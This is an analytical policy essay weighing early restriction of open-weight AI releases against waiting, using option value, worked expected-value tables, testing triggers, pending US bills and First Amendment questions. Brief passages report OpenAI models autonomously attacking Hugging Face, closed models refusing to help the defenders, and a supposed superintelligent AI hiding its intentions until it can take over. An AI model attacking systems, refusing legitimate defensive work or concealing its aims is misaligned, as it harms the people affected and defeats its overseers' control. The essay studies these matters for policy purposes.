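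Kydland and Prescott recommend that governments bind themselves to rules, and give patents as an example of where they already do. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, but a government that cancelled patents would discourage future inventors, so the law fixes the length of protection in advance. A rule can also allow for changing circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts a rule of "no flood relief, period" with rules that set different responses to different events. A law that blocked a model's release only if the model failed a specified test would be a rule of the second kind. Time inconsistency is therefore a reason to prepare for a later restriction, but it does not show that waiting is incoherent.

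### The value of keeping options open

A different line of thought in economics, which goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), starts from decisions that nobody can undo. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) retells their example of a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging. Logging the forest is irreversible. If the authorities expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, preserving it has an extra value, because they can still choose to log it later in light of what they learn. Economists call this option value.

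Some invented figures show how it applies to publishing a single model. Suppose publication brings a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a harm of 30 if it is dangerous, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous. Publishing today has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it looks worthwhile. Now suppose three months of testing would establish whether the model is safe but would reduce the benefit to 9. The developer would then publish only if the model was safe, and the expected value would be 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

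If the tests could not resolve any of the uncertainty, the developer would face the same gamble three months later, with an expected value of 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* states more generally that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

The economists who recommend waiting want to delay irreversible steps. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so option value is a reason to delay release. The "safe now, dangerous later" position is to delay restriction instead. Sunstein thinks delaying regulation to learn more makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime. He cites the judge Richard Posner's argument that modest cuts in greenhouse gases now are like buying an option to stop global warming more cheaply later.

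Irreversibility can also count against early bans. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that regulation has sunk costs. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. Preventing permanent damage has what he calls a sunk benefit, which is a reason to act early. Which matters more depends on the case. In his basic model, the government can adopt a policy only once and can never undo it. It should therefore wait until expected damage is higher than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would require, and this threshold rises with uncertainty about the damage.

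An early ban on open models would also have effects that lifting it could not undo. Startups that failed because of it would not come back, and researchers would have moved to other subjects. Sunstein warns that irreversibility "might well lie on all sides". With any particular model, though, a developer can hold it back and still publish it later, but can never withdraw it once it is published. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution both about releasing a model that might be dangerous and about permanently banning all open models.

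*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) shows that a regulator can allow a technology gradually without losing the ability to stop. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it can never scale back down. People learn about the dangers partly by using the technology and partly as time passes. The firm takes more risk than society would want because it ignores some of the harm or captures too much of the gain. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on the technology at each date that the regulator adjusts as it learns. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator never has reason to replace.

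Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can always enforce the cap, though, but a real regulator might be unable to once people depend on open-weight models. They concede that action might not be taken even if it were warranted. They also say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This is a fair point in favour of waiting, since use produces information and an early limit on use gives some of it up.

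### A worked example

Whether waiting is a mistake depends on how much it lowers the chance of a later restriction and on what it gains in return. All the figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them:

- Openness now is worth B = 10, compared with limiting releases early.
- There is a probability p = 0.2 that a later restriction will be needed.
- If it is needed and it passes, it will avert a net harm H = 200. "Net" means after subtracting what users lose.
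- If it is needed, it passes with probability 0.7 if the government limited releases early, and 0.4 if the government waited and dependence grew.

Limiting early is worth 0.2 × 200 × 0.7 = 28. Waiting is worth 0.2 × 200 × 0.4 = 16, plus the 10 from openness, for a total of 26. Limiting early is slightly better, even with an 80 percent chance that no restriction will ever be needed.

The result is easy to reverse. If dependence lowers the chance of a restriction only to 0.5, waiting is worth 10 + 20 = 30 and is the better choice. In general, limiting early is better only if waiting lowers the chance of a restriction by more than B/(pH), which here is 10/40 = 0.25. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

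| Assumption | Chance of restriction after early limits | Chance after waiting | Value of limiting early | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.7 | 0.4 | 28 | 26 |
| Dependence matters less | 0.7 | 0.5 | 28 | 30 |
| Foreign releases build dependence anyway | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 26 |
| The danger is half as likely (p = 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 14 | 18 |
| The harm is twice as large (H = 400) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 56 | 42 |

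People who agree completely about dependence can therefore still disagree about waiting if they differ on how likely or how bad the danger is. Even if waiting made a later restriction impossible, it would be the better choice for anyone who valued openness now at more than 28.

Foreign releases are the most realistic of these complications. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes what happened when OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, users could have built on plenty of other models. A country that limits only its own developers may give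 up most of the benefit of openness and still face dependent users later. A domestic restriction would also prevent less harm if attackers could download an equally dangerous foreign model, which would lower H.

### Do users depend on the models that a government would restrict?

Defenders of waiting can reply that today's users depend on safe models, while a later restriction would apply to dangerous ones. Özcan and colleagues, who want governments to act early, agree that developers would not have to withdraw existing models, since many may count as low-risk. For a new model above the danger threshold, they suggest that developers let only vetted researchers download it.

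This reply is mostly right. Blocking new releases takes nothing away from people who already have a working model, so dependence on safe models should reduce the chance of a well-designed restriction less than it would reduce the chance of a general ban. In the worked example, the reduction could easily be smaller than the break-even point of 0.25.

But the reply works only if the government spots the danger before the developer publishes the model. Leading models are general-purpose, so the same model can write software for one bank and break into another. Once it is public, companies will adopt it for ordinary work, and a government that discovers the danger afterwards will have to deal with companies that already use the dangerous model itself. The government may not have much time to spot the danger. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported that the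 industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Zhipu's newest open model already had them in September.

### Would a serious incident change the politics?

In the same essay, the blogger Scott Alexander makes the best case for waiting. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but readily accepts drastic measures after the first one, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He therefore argues that people should put political effort into early action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't think it is true of crime with open models, because he expects governments to panic and ban the models if criminals use them to cause billions of dollars in damage.

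Alexander applies this to biological attacks as well. He argues that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects that the first two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax mailing would be enough to bring a ban. He also raises the best objection, which is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt one between those two stages.

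A rough calculation shows how serious this objection is. If somebody attempts an AI-assisted biological attack once every two years on average, and models go from slightly to extremely helpful in six months, the chance of at least one attempt during those six months is only about 22 percent. Alexander answers that AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone will get people's attention.

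A frightening incident may also weaken political support for restricting open models. In July 2026, OpenAI's closed models autonomously attacked Hugging Face. The attack became an argument for open weights because closed models refused to help the defenders, who then turned to a Chinese open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. They used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

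Even if an incident persuades legislators, the attacker's model will already be on thousands of machines. This may be tolerable after a wave of hacking, because companies can fix the flaws the attackers used, but nobody can fix a population's vulnerability to a new virus so quickly. A panicked legislature might also ban far more than it needs to, so people who value open models have their own reason to want a narrow rule in place first.

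An incident could raise the chance of a restriction well above 0.4, but it would also lower H, because some of the harm would already have happened and the weights would already be public.

### Does early restriction have the same problem?

Restrictions create interest groups too. If a government limits open models, the companies that sell closed ones will gain customers and want to keep them. CSET quotes an early complaint that lobbyists for large companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to win licensing rules that would hold back open-source competitors. In July 2026 the Open Source Initiative warned that restrictions would push startups towards a few closed services, at prices set by the companies that wanted the restrictions.

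Mandatory testing could have a milder version of the same effect. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that a well-funded laboratory can afford safety testing more easily than a small open-source team. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei responds by supporting proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models developed by startups and universities. AI Frontiers replies that under such exemptions, open models keep improving until they cross the threshold, and their developers then suddenly face uncertain liability.

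The worked example can include this problem. The danger never appears with probability 0.8. If the government has limited releases early in that case, and closed-model companies keep the limits in place for a second period, society loses another 10. If the companies would succeed half of the time, limiting early is worth 28 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 24, less than the 26 from waiting. On these figures, waiting is better once the chance that unneeded limits survive exceeds one in four. Limits that expire unless the legislature renews them would reduce that chance.

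Early restrictions also have to pass, and the lawmaking of 2023 to 2025 showed that developers and investors resist them even when few users depend on open models. If these opponents are already strong enough to win, dependence adds little to their strength, and the drop from waiting is small. The example also assumes that a government can simply choose early limits, whereas a campaigner can only try to get them passed. A campaign with a 30 percent chance of success is worth 0.3 × 28 + 0.7 × 26 = 26.6, which is 0.6 more than doing nothing. The effort required could easily outweigh that gain. Alexander similarly argues that fighting for a ban now would use up all of its supporters' political capital and still fail.

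He is probably right about a ban, but narrower early measures have done better than the reply suggests. The EU passed duties for the most capable models, and California's legislature approved SB 1047 by large margins before Newsom vetoed it.

### Does wide use make people safer?

The industry letter that Microsoft published claims that open models help defenders, and the Hugging Face attack partly supports this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI let the team do in hours what would usually take days, and that running an open model kept the stolen credentials inside the company. The Open Source Initiative adds that American researchers can examine Chinese models only while the weights are available to them. If the United States cut off its own access, everyone else would still have the models and Americans would know less about them.

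Whether publishing a model helps defenders more than attackers depends on who could get a similar model anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer's choice to publish or withhold an AI system. If the developer withholds it, others may still obtain an equivalent through theft, distillation or a foreign release. In the paper's baseline, which is assumed rather than measured, this takes sophisticated attackers 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years.

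If a model were withheld for a year, a sophisticated attacker would have a 61 percent chance of having an equivalent one by then, and a defender a 50 percent chance. Immediate publication would raise both to 100 percent, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender. Withholding the model would therefore hold back defenders more than it would sophisticated attackers, who worry governments most.

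A third group, the opportunists, have almost no other way to get such a model, so publication would raise their access from nearly zero to 100 percent. Commey's figures favour release if the main danger comes from state agencies and organised criminals, but withholding if it comes from large numbers of amateurs. The analysis also includes a one-time penalty for release because nobody can recall the weights. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

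Developers could also give defenders a head start by offering selected defenders early access before public release. In Commey's model, this works only if defenders deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If deployment takes six months on average and the public release comes after six months, a given defender has about a 52 percent chance of finishing in time, under Commey's assumption about attackers.

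The industry letter goes too far in treating the advantage to defenders as general. Amodei thinks open models are at least as likely to favor attackers, especially in biology. Open models do help defenders in cybersecurity, and that benefit should be counted in B. If it raises B from 10 to 15, waiting is still the better choice unless waiting lowers the chance of a later restriction by more than 0.375.

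### What would a secure later restriction be worth?

In the worked example, a government could also leave releases open while taking steps to keep a later restriction possible. If those steps preserved the full 0.7 chance, the result would be worth 10 + 28 = 38, compared with 28 for limiting releases early and 26 for waiting unprepared. The government could spend up to 10 on these steps and still do at least as well as by limiting releases early.

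Waiting does not always fail without such preparation. Congress made carriers remove Huawei's equipment years after they had come to rely on it, and the American government cut off access to Fable in June 2026 with no special preparation. China could probably stop its developers' releases whenever it chose. Waiting is more likely to fail for an American restriction on a popular open model, which would need new legal powers and have to take effect before the weights were public. Without preparation, the government would have to win a major political fight in the few months between learning of the danger and the model's release.

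Only the claim that waiting has a downside holds up, because it requires only that dependence makes a later restriction somewhat less likely. The replies give reasons to think this effect is probably smaller, but they don't show that it is zero. It doesn't follow that governments should restrict open models now, because the benefits of openness may be larger than the downside of waiting. But even people who are confident that waiting is right have reason to reduce that downside. In the example, every ten percentage points added to the chance of a needed restriction are worth 4, so even a measure that helped only a little could be worthwhile if its own downsides were small.

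## What could be done now to keep a later restriction possible?

A government that does not restrict open-weight releases today can still prepare to stop a dangerous one later. The table matches the main options to the six steps of the dependence argument, from adoption (step 1) to a failed restriction (step 6).

| Measure | Step it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A required test, with a result fixed in advance that stops a release | 5: legislators weigh a visible loss against an uncertain harm | Testing, delay, and some harmless models held back |
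| Exemptions for smaller models | 4: losers organise | Small models that turn out to be dangerous escape the rule |
| Records of which models a product contains, and tested replacements | 3: losing a model is expensive | Paperwork and duplicate work for companies |
| Grandfathering, phase-in, compensation and access for vetted researchers | 3 and 4 | Public money, and risky copies that stay in use |
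| Control over repositories, hosts, chips and government purchasing | None directly, but a restriction that works is easier to defend | Burdens on companies that did not make the model |

### A test with a consequence

A trigger is a test result or event, fixed in advance, at which a restriction takes effect. A law with a trigger for open models would have to settle five things:

1. Coverage: which developers must have their models tested.
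2. The test: what evaluators measure, such as how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen. They should also test a version with its refusals removed, because an attacker will use that one.
3. The line: how much help is too much.
4. The consequence: the developer may not publish the weights. It could still sell access to the model as a closed service and watch for misuse.
5. The way back: the developer can remove the dangerous knowledge and take the test again, or appeal.

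Anthropic supports the first two, and says that recent industry proposals would have the most capable models tested, whatever their country of origin and whether or not they are open. It is less definite about what should happen to models that fail. MacCarthy writes that reviews will be ineffective unless the government bans those models. He also responds to the objection that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, saying that closed models can lose theirs too, through fine-tuning or distillation. They can, but the developer of a closed model can notice and cut the customer off, so a better answer to the objection is to test open models with their safeguards removed.

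Critics think such proposals would restrict far more than their supporters admit. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. The accusation would be fair if the law required developers to monitor their models or keep safeguards in place after release, since no open developer can do either. But a law that required only capability tests would let developers release any model that passed as they did before.

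Brookings says policies that impede American open-weight development are the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, prefers to "regulate conduct, not code", though it was arguing against blanket bans on Chinese models. Punishing conduct works for most crimes, but it protects poorly against a pandemic because the punishment would come after the deaths.

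A testing law can also be too weak from the start. In June 2026 a leading AI developer proposed a plan to the US government that included mandatory tests before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the evaluator could not block a release and that developers could release their models once a deadline had passed. If an agency finishes testing an open-weight model even a week late, the weights may already be public, and they can't be recalled.

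### Do developers' own promises bind them?

Several companies already have something like a trigger in their safety policies. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, since replaced by its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, set risk levels at which the company would withhold a model. Such promises are easy to make and need no legislation. But Özcan and colleagues point out that the 2025 framework did not commit Meta to publishing its assessments, so outsiders could not check whether it had followed its own rules.

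California's SB 53 turned these promises into legal duties, although a company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the reasons. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would partly limit that freedom. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), large developers would have to write, publish and comply with a framework covering catastrophic-risk thresholds and deployment decisions. The framework would have to meet minimum requirements set under the bill, and an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Meta could then change its threshold but could not drop it.

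These duties often deal more with theft than with publication. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state, European and voluntary rules and finds that nearly all of them require developers to protect weights from unauthorised access. A developer can meet that requirement and still publish the weights.

### Leaving small models out

Exempting small models is the easiest way to reduce opposition, because companies that use only those models have no reason to fight a law that will never apply to them. Most of the bills do this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft on which the FRONTIER Act is based covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds a revenue threshold for their developers.

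Both thresholds could miss capable open models. A company that gives its model away may earn little, however capable the model is. Training methods also improve, so a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today may take far fewer in three years. Trahan's summary says that an official could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by rule, but does not mention a power to lower them. If the final text is the same, the official could narrow the law's coverage without a vote in Congress but could not widen it.

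A better exemption would combine a low threshold with a cheap first test. Developers would run a short set of standard questions, and only models that did well on the questions about dangerous capabilities would need a full evaluation. Small developers would still have to pay for the first test, so the exemption would win over fewer of them.

### Making replacement cheaper

The "AI bill of materials" that the House committees recommended would list the models inside a product. A useful entry would include the base model and its version, who fine-tuned it and on what data, and which parts of the product use it. With such an entry, Cursor's customers would have known which model Composer 2 was built on.

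Such a list shows a company what it would have to replace, although it does not make any model easier to replace. It would also let the government estimate how many products a ban would break, instead of relying on startups' warnings. Some developers would object to revealing their base model to competitors, but the list does not have to be public to be useful for planning, so they could give it to customers and regulators in confidence.

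The next step is to keep a replacement ready. A hospital buying an AI product could require its supplier to keep the training data and tests, name a second model, and try switching to it once a year. Standard interfaces already make the simplest switches easy.

Companies will probably prepare less for a ban than society would want. The company in the earlier example would have to spend $400,000 on a rebuild after a ban. Suppose that spending $40,000 a year on a tested fallback would cut the rebuild to $100,000. The fallback saves $300,000 if the ban comes, so it pays for itself only if the company thinks the chance of a ban is more than 13 percent each year. Few companies are likely to think the chance is that high. The company also ignores the benefit to everyone else, since a government can act more easily when companies are well prepared. A purchasing rule or a small subsidy could make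 up the shortfall in preparation.

A fallback leaves the higher running costs in place, and only better and cheaper closed services would reduce them. To attract users of open models, a closed developer would have to keep a fixed version available for years, run the model where the customer's data is already stored, and let customers fine-tune it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse, so moving some users to hosted services might also reduce misuse.

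Hosted services can satisfy a company that wants low prices and customisation, but some users will never accept them, such as a ministry that wants a copy nobody can switch off. The industry letter that Microsoft published strongly emphasises customers' control over the technology they rely on, and the customers who lost Fable overnight in June 2026 would probably agree that such control is important.

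### Softening the loss

Grandfathering removes most of the immediate loss from a restriction, because everything already in use stays legal. China's October draft exempted weights that were already public. But if Congress announced that every model published before January would be exempt, a developer with a nearly finished model would have a strong reason to rush to publish it in December. The law could avoid this by setting the cut-off at the date the bill was introduced, though developers would call that unfair.

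The exemption should also have a limit, because evaluators may later discover that a grandfathered model is dangerous, or a new fine-tuning method may make it dangerous. A law could let companies keep using such a model on their own machines while requiring repositories and hosts to stop distributing it. Private copies would remain, as they would even under a stricter law.

If companies know that the government will compensate them for losses from a restriction, they have less reason to avoid those losses. A fund could pay only companies that had kept a list of their models and tested a replacement. This would reward preparation and give the government the records it needs to check claims. A phase-in could give companies time to replace a model, provided that repositories stop distributing it immediately.

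For researchers who need to study a model that has failed the test, Özcan and colleagues suggest access rules like those of medical databases such as dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which share sensitive data only with approved users who meet security standards. They also propose sandboxes, where researchers can work with a model without having a copy of its weights. A sandbox would need to expose the model's internal calculations to allow interpretability research.

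Vetted access would win over some of the most respected opponents of a restriction, but someone would have to fund it, and a single leak would undo it. Stolen weights could be on a file-sharing network the same day, so a careful programme would let many people use the models in sandboxes but allow very few to download the weights.

A developer might also be able to make a model that failed a test safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues describe "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. They consider both unproven. Anthropic mentions its more recent work with the company AE Studio on modular training. If any of these methods works, failing a test will mean a delay instead of a permanent ban, and developers will have less reason to fight the test.

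### What the government can reach after release

Once weights are public, a government can still act on the repositories and cloud companies that most people use to get and run them. MacCarthy compares outlawed models to stolen credit cards, which people can still buy, but only in places that ordinary companies avoid. He concedes that a government could not reach offshore hosts.

Repositories can block exact copies of a banned model by comparing each upload's digital fingerprint with a list of banned files, but any change to the weights, even compression, changes the fingerprint. To catch modified versions, they would have to test suspicious uploads or wait for reports. Cloud providers would also struggle to detect a banned model, because customers who rent chips do not have to say which model they run. Providers could more easily stop selling the model as a service, which would end much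 of its commercial use.

Governments have more leverage over Chinese developers when the developers charge money. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes their strategy as giving the weights away and selling the services around them. She discusses putting pressure on that business through sanctions and through liability for companies that host Chinese models. Liability would be powerful, perhaps too powerful, because a cautious host might drop every Chinese model, including harmless ones. That would have much the same effect as the broad ban that startups fought in July.

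Anthropic favours controls on chips partly because they slow the training of models that American law cannot reach. Truth on the Market calls for the government to abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims. Controls on the models themselves are even less compatible with open release. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy open access, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

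Purchasing rules are the easiest to impose, because the government can decide what it buys without anyone else's agreement. The order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies is an example. A rule that would do more to keep a later restriction possible is to buy only products whose base model had passed the test. Suppliers would get used to asking for the result, though the rule would not stop any attackers.

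None of these controls affects private copies or stops a foreign developer from publishing. A second Just Security article argues that shutting down American open releases would push the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. This warning applies less to a trigger that stops only the few models that fail the test, but those would include some of the best. MacCarthy would require every developer to pass the test for access to the American market, and he thinks this would give Washington something to bargain with in safety talks with Beijing.

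### Where the American bills stand

Three proposals before Congress in 2026 would let the federal government stop a model.

| Proposal | Power over a model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Block the release of certain models judged unsafe; the developer could go to federal court | No published text; talks at a standstill on 29 September |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees since 23 July |
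| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Order a developer to shut down or slow a model | Unveiled on 23 July |

The Senate draft comes closest to a release restriction. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The companies named as having models advanced enough to qualify were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models are closed. It is unclear whether the bill would cover Meta or Moonshot.

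Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session to vote on amendments before the August recess. By late September he was saying the next one would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October the committee's senior Democrat published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

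The FRONTIER Act has a published text and six sponsors from both parties, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action since its referral to committee. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Its emergency power is poorly suited to open weights because it requires the danger to be imminent. The power would work fully only before a developer publishes the weights, when an attack may still be months away and depend on someone who has not yet thought of it.

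The AI Kill Switch Act brings back the shutdown requirement that caused so much trouble in SB 1047. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that developers would have to be able to shut a model down fully, and that defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Nobody can shut down published weights. The bill applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. If that means revenue from the model itself, the bill might not cover a developer that gives its model away.

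Industry has already objected to the House's plans. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, on the other hand, insists that private auditors can never replace the government's authority to act.

### Are weights speech?

Any American law that stops a developer from publishing weights will probably be challenged in court. If publishing weights counts as speech under the First Amendment, the government may have to show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Most laws held to this standard, known as strict scrutiny, fail it.

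In the encryption cases of the 1990s, programmers argued that source code is speech because people use it to explain ideas to each other. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions for machines. People don't read weights to learn what the developer thinks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

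Others start from what the model produces. One Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expressive activity, so they have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. He adds that a developer who chooses training data and guardrails exercises editorial control, much as a newspaper does. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends safety laws but grants that weights and outputs have some First Amendment dimension.

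The courts have not settled the question, so *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whatever the answer. A well-known model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court promptly and prove the case there. The Senate draft, as reported, looks risky by that standard because it leaves the developer to bring the challenge.

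A rule that blocks only models that fail a biological test would be easier to defend than a broad ban. Preventing a pandemic is about as compelling as a government interest can be, and the rule would leave nearly all other publication unrestricted. Rules on what the government buys would be even easier to defend.

### Why wouldn't opponents block the trigger too?

In the earlier example, limiting releases now was worth 28 and waiting unprepared was worth 26. Suppose the government leaves releases open but sets a trigger now for restricting them later. Testing and delay reduce the value by 1, but the chance that a needed restriction is imposed rises from 0.4 to 0.6. This option is worth 10 − 1 + 0.2 × 200 × 0.6 = 33, more than either alternative.

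This assumes that the trigger is adopted, stays in force and is enforced. Let s be the probability that it is in force and officials enforce it when a dangerous model arrives. Otherwise, the chance of a restriction falls back to 0.4. The trigger is then worth 25 + 8s, which is better than waiting if s is above 1/8 and better than limiting releases now if s is above 3/8, so a trigger can be worth setting even if it will probably fail.

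A failed trigger could also do damage, because legislators might believe they had dealt with the problem, or a weak federal law might override stronger state ones. If a failed trigger lowered the chance of a restriction to 0.3, setting one would be worth 21 + 12s, and s would have to exceed about 42 percent for that to be better than waiting. This is a reason to look closely at any bill that overrides state laws in exchange for a power to block releases. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors narrowed the override in their earlier draft to three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

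It is hard to judge whether a trigger could pass. SB 1047 had one, and developers and investors fought it even though there was little dependence on open-weight models to defend. Those companies are still there, and the 2026 industry letter rules out acting on a test alone. But a trigger passed now would take no product away from anyone, and the developers don't know whose model will fail first. They are also divided, since Anthropic supports mandatory testing. A law passed after a popular model had failed would face opposition from the same developers and from customers waiting for that model.

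Repeal is also a danger. On 13 January 2025 the Biden administration published an export rule covering the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that it exempted published weights, so it barely touched open developers. The next administration still moved to rescind it within four months. An agency can withdraw its own rule, but repealing a statute takes both chambers of Congress, so the inertia that makes a trigger hard to pass would later protect it. An expiry date would remove that protection, though expiry dates make sense for broad limits that may prove unnecessary.

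Presidents can also decline to enforce a statute, as Trump did with the TikTok law. A rule that bars developers from publishing a model until it passes a test would keep releases blocked if officials did nothing, whereas a rule that makes the government go to court to stop each release would let them proceed. The first design is much stronger politically but weaker under *Freedman*. A compromise would be a short automatic hold after a failed test, during which the government must go to court. Publishing the failed result would also help, because officials would then have to explain publicly why they were allowing the release.

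A trigger would also gain defenders who benefit from it, as Pierson's veterans did from their pensions. The FRONTIER Act would create a business for licensed auditors, and developers whose models had passed would not want rivals to skip the test. But auditors have more interest in the audits than in the power to block a release, so they might accept a law that kept the audits and dropped that power.

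The government could make a later restriction more likely to succeed by testing models before release now, before it needs to restrict one. If evaluators tested every leading open model from now on, and nearly all of them passed, developers would have less to fear from the test and officials would learn where it goes wrong. When a model did fail, the dispute would be about one unreleased model that nobody had built anything on yet.
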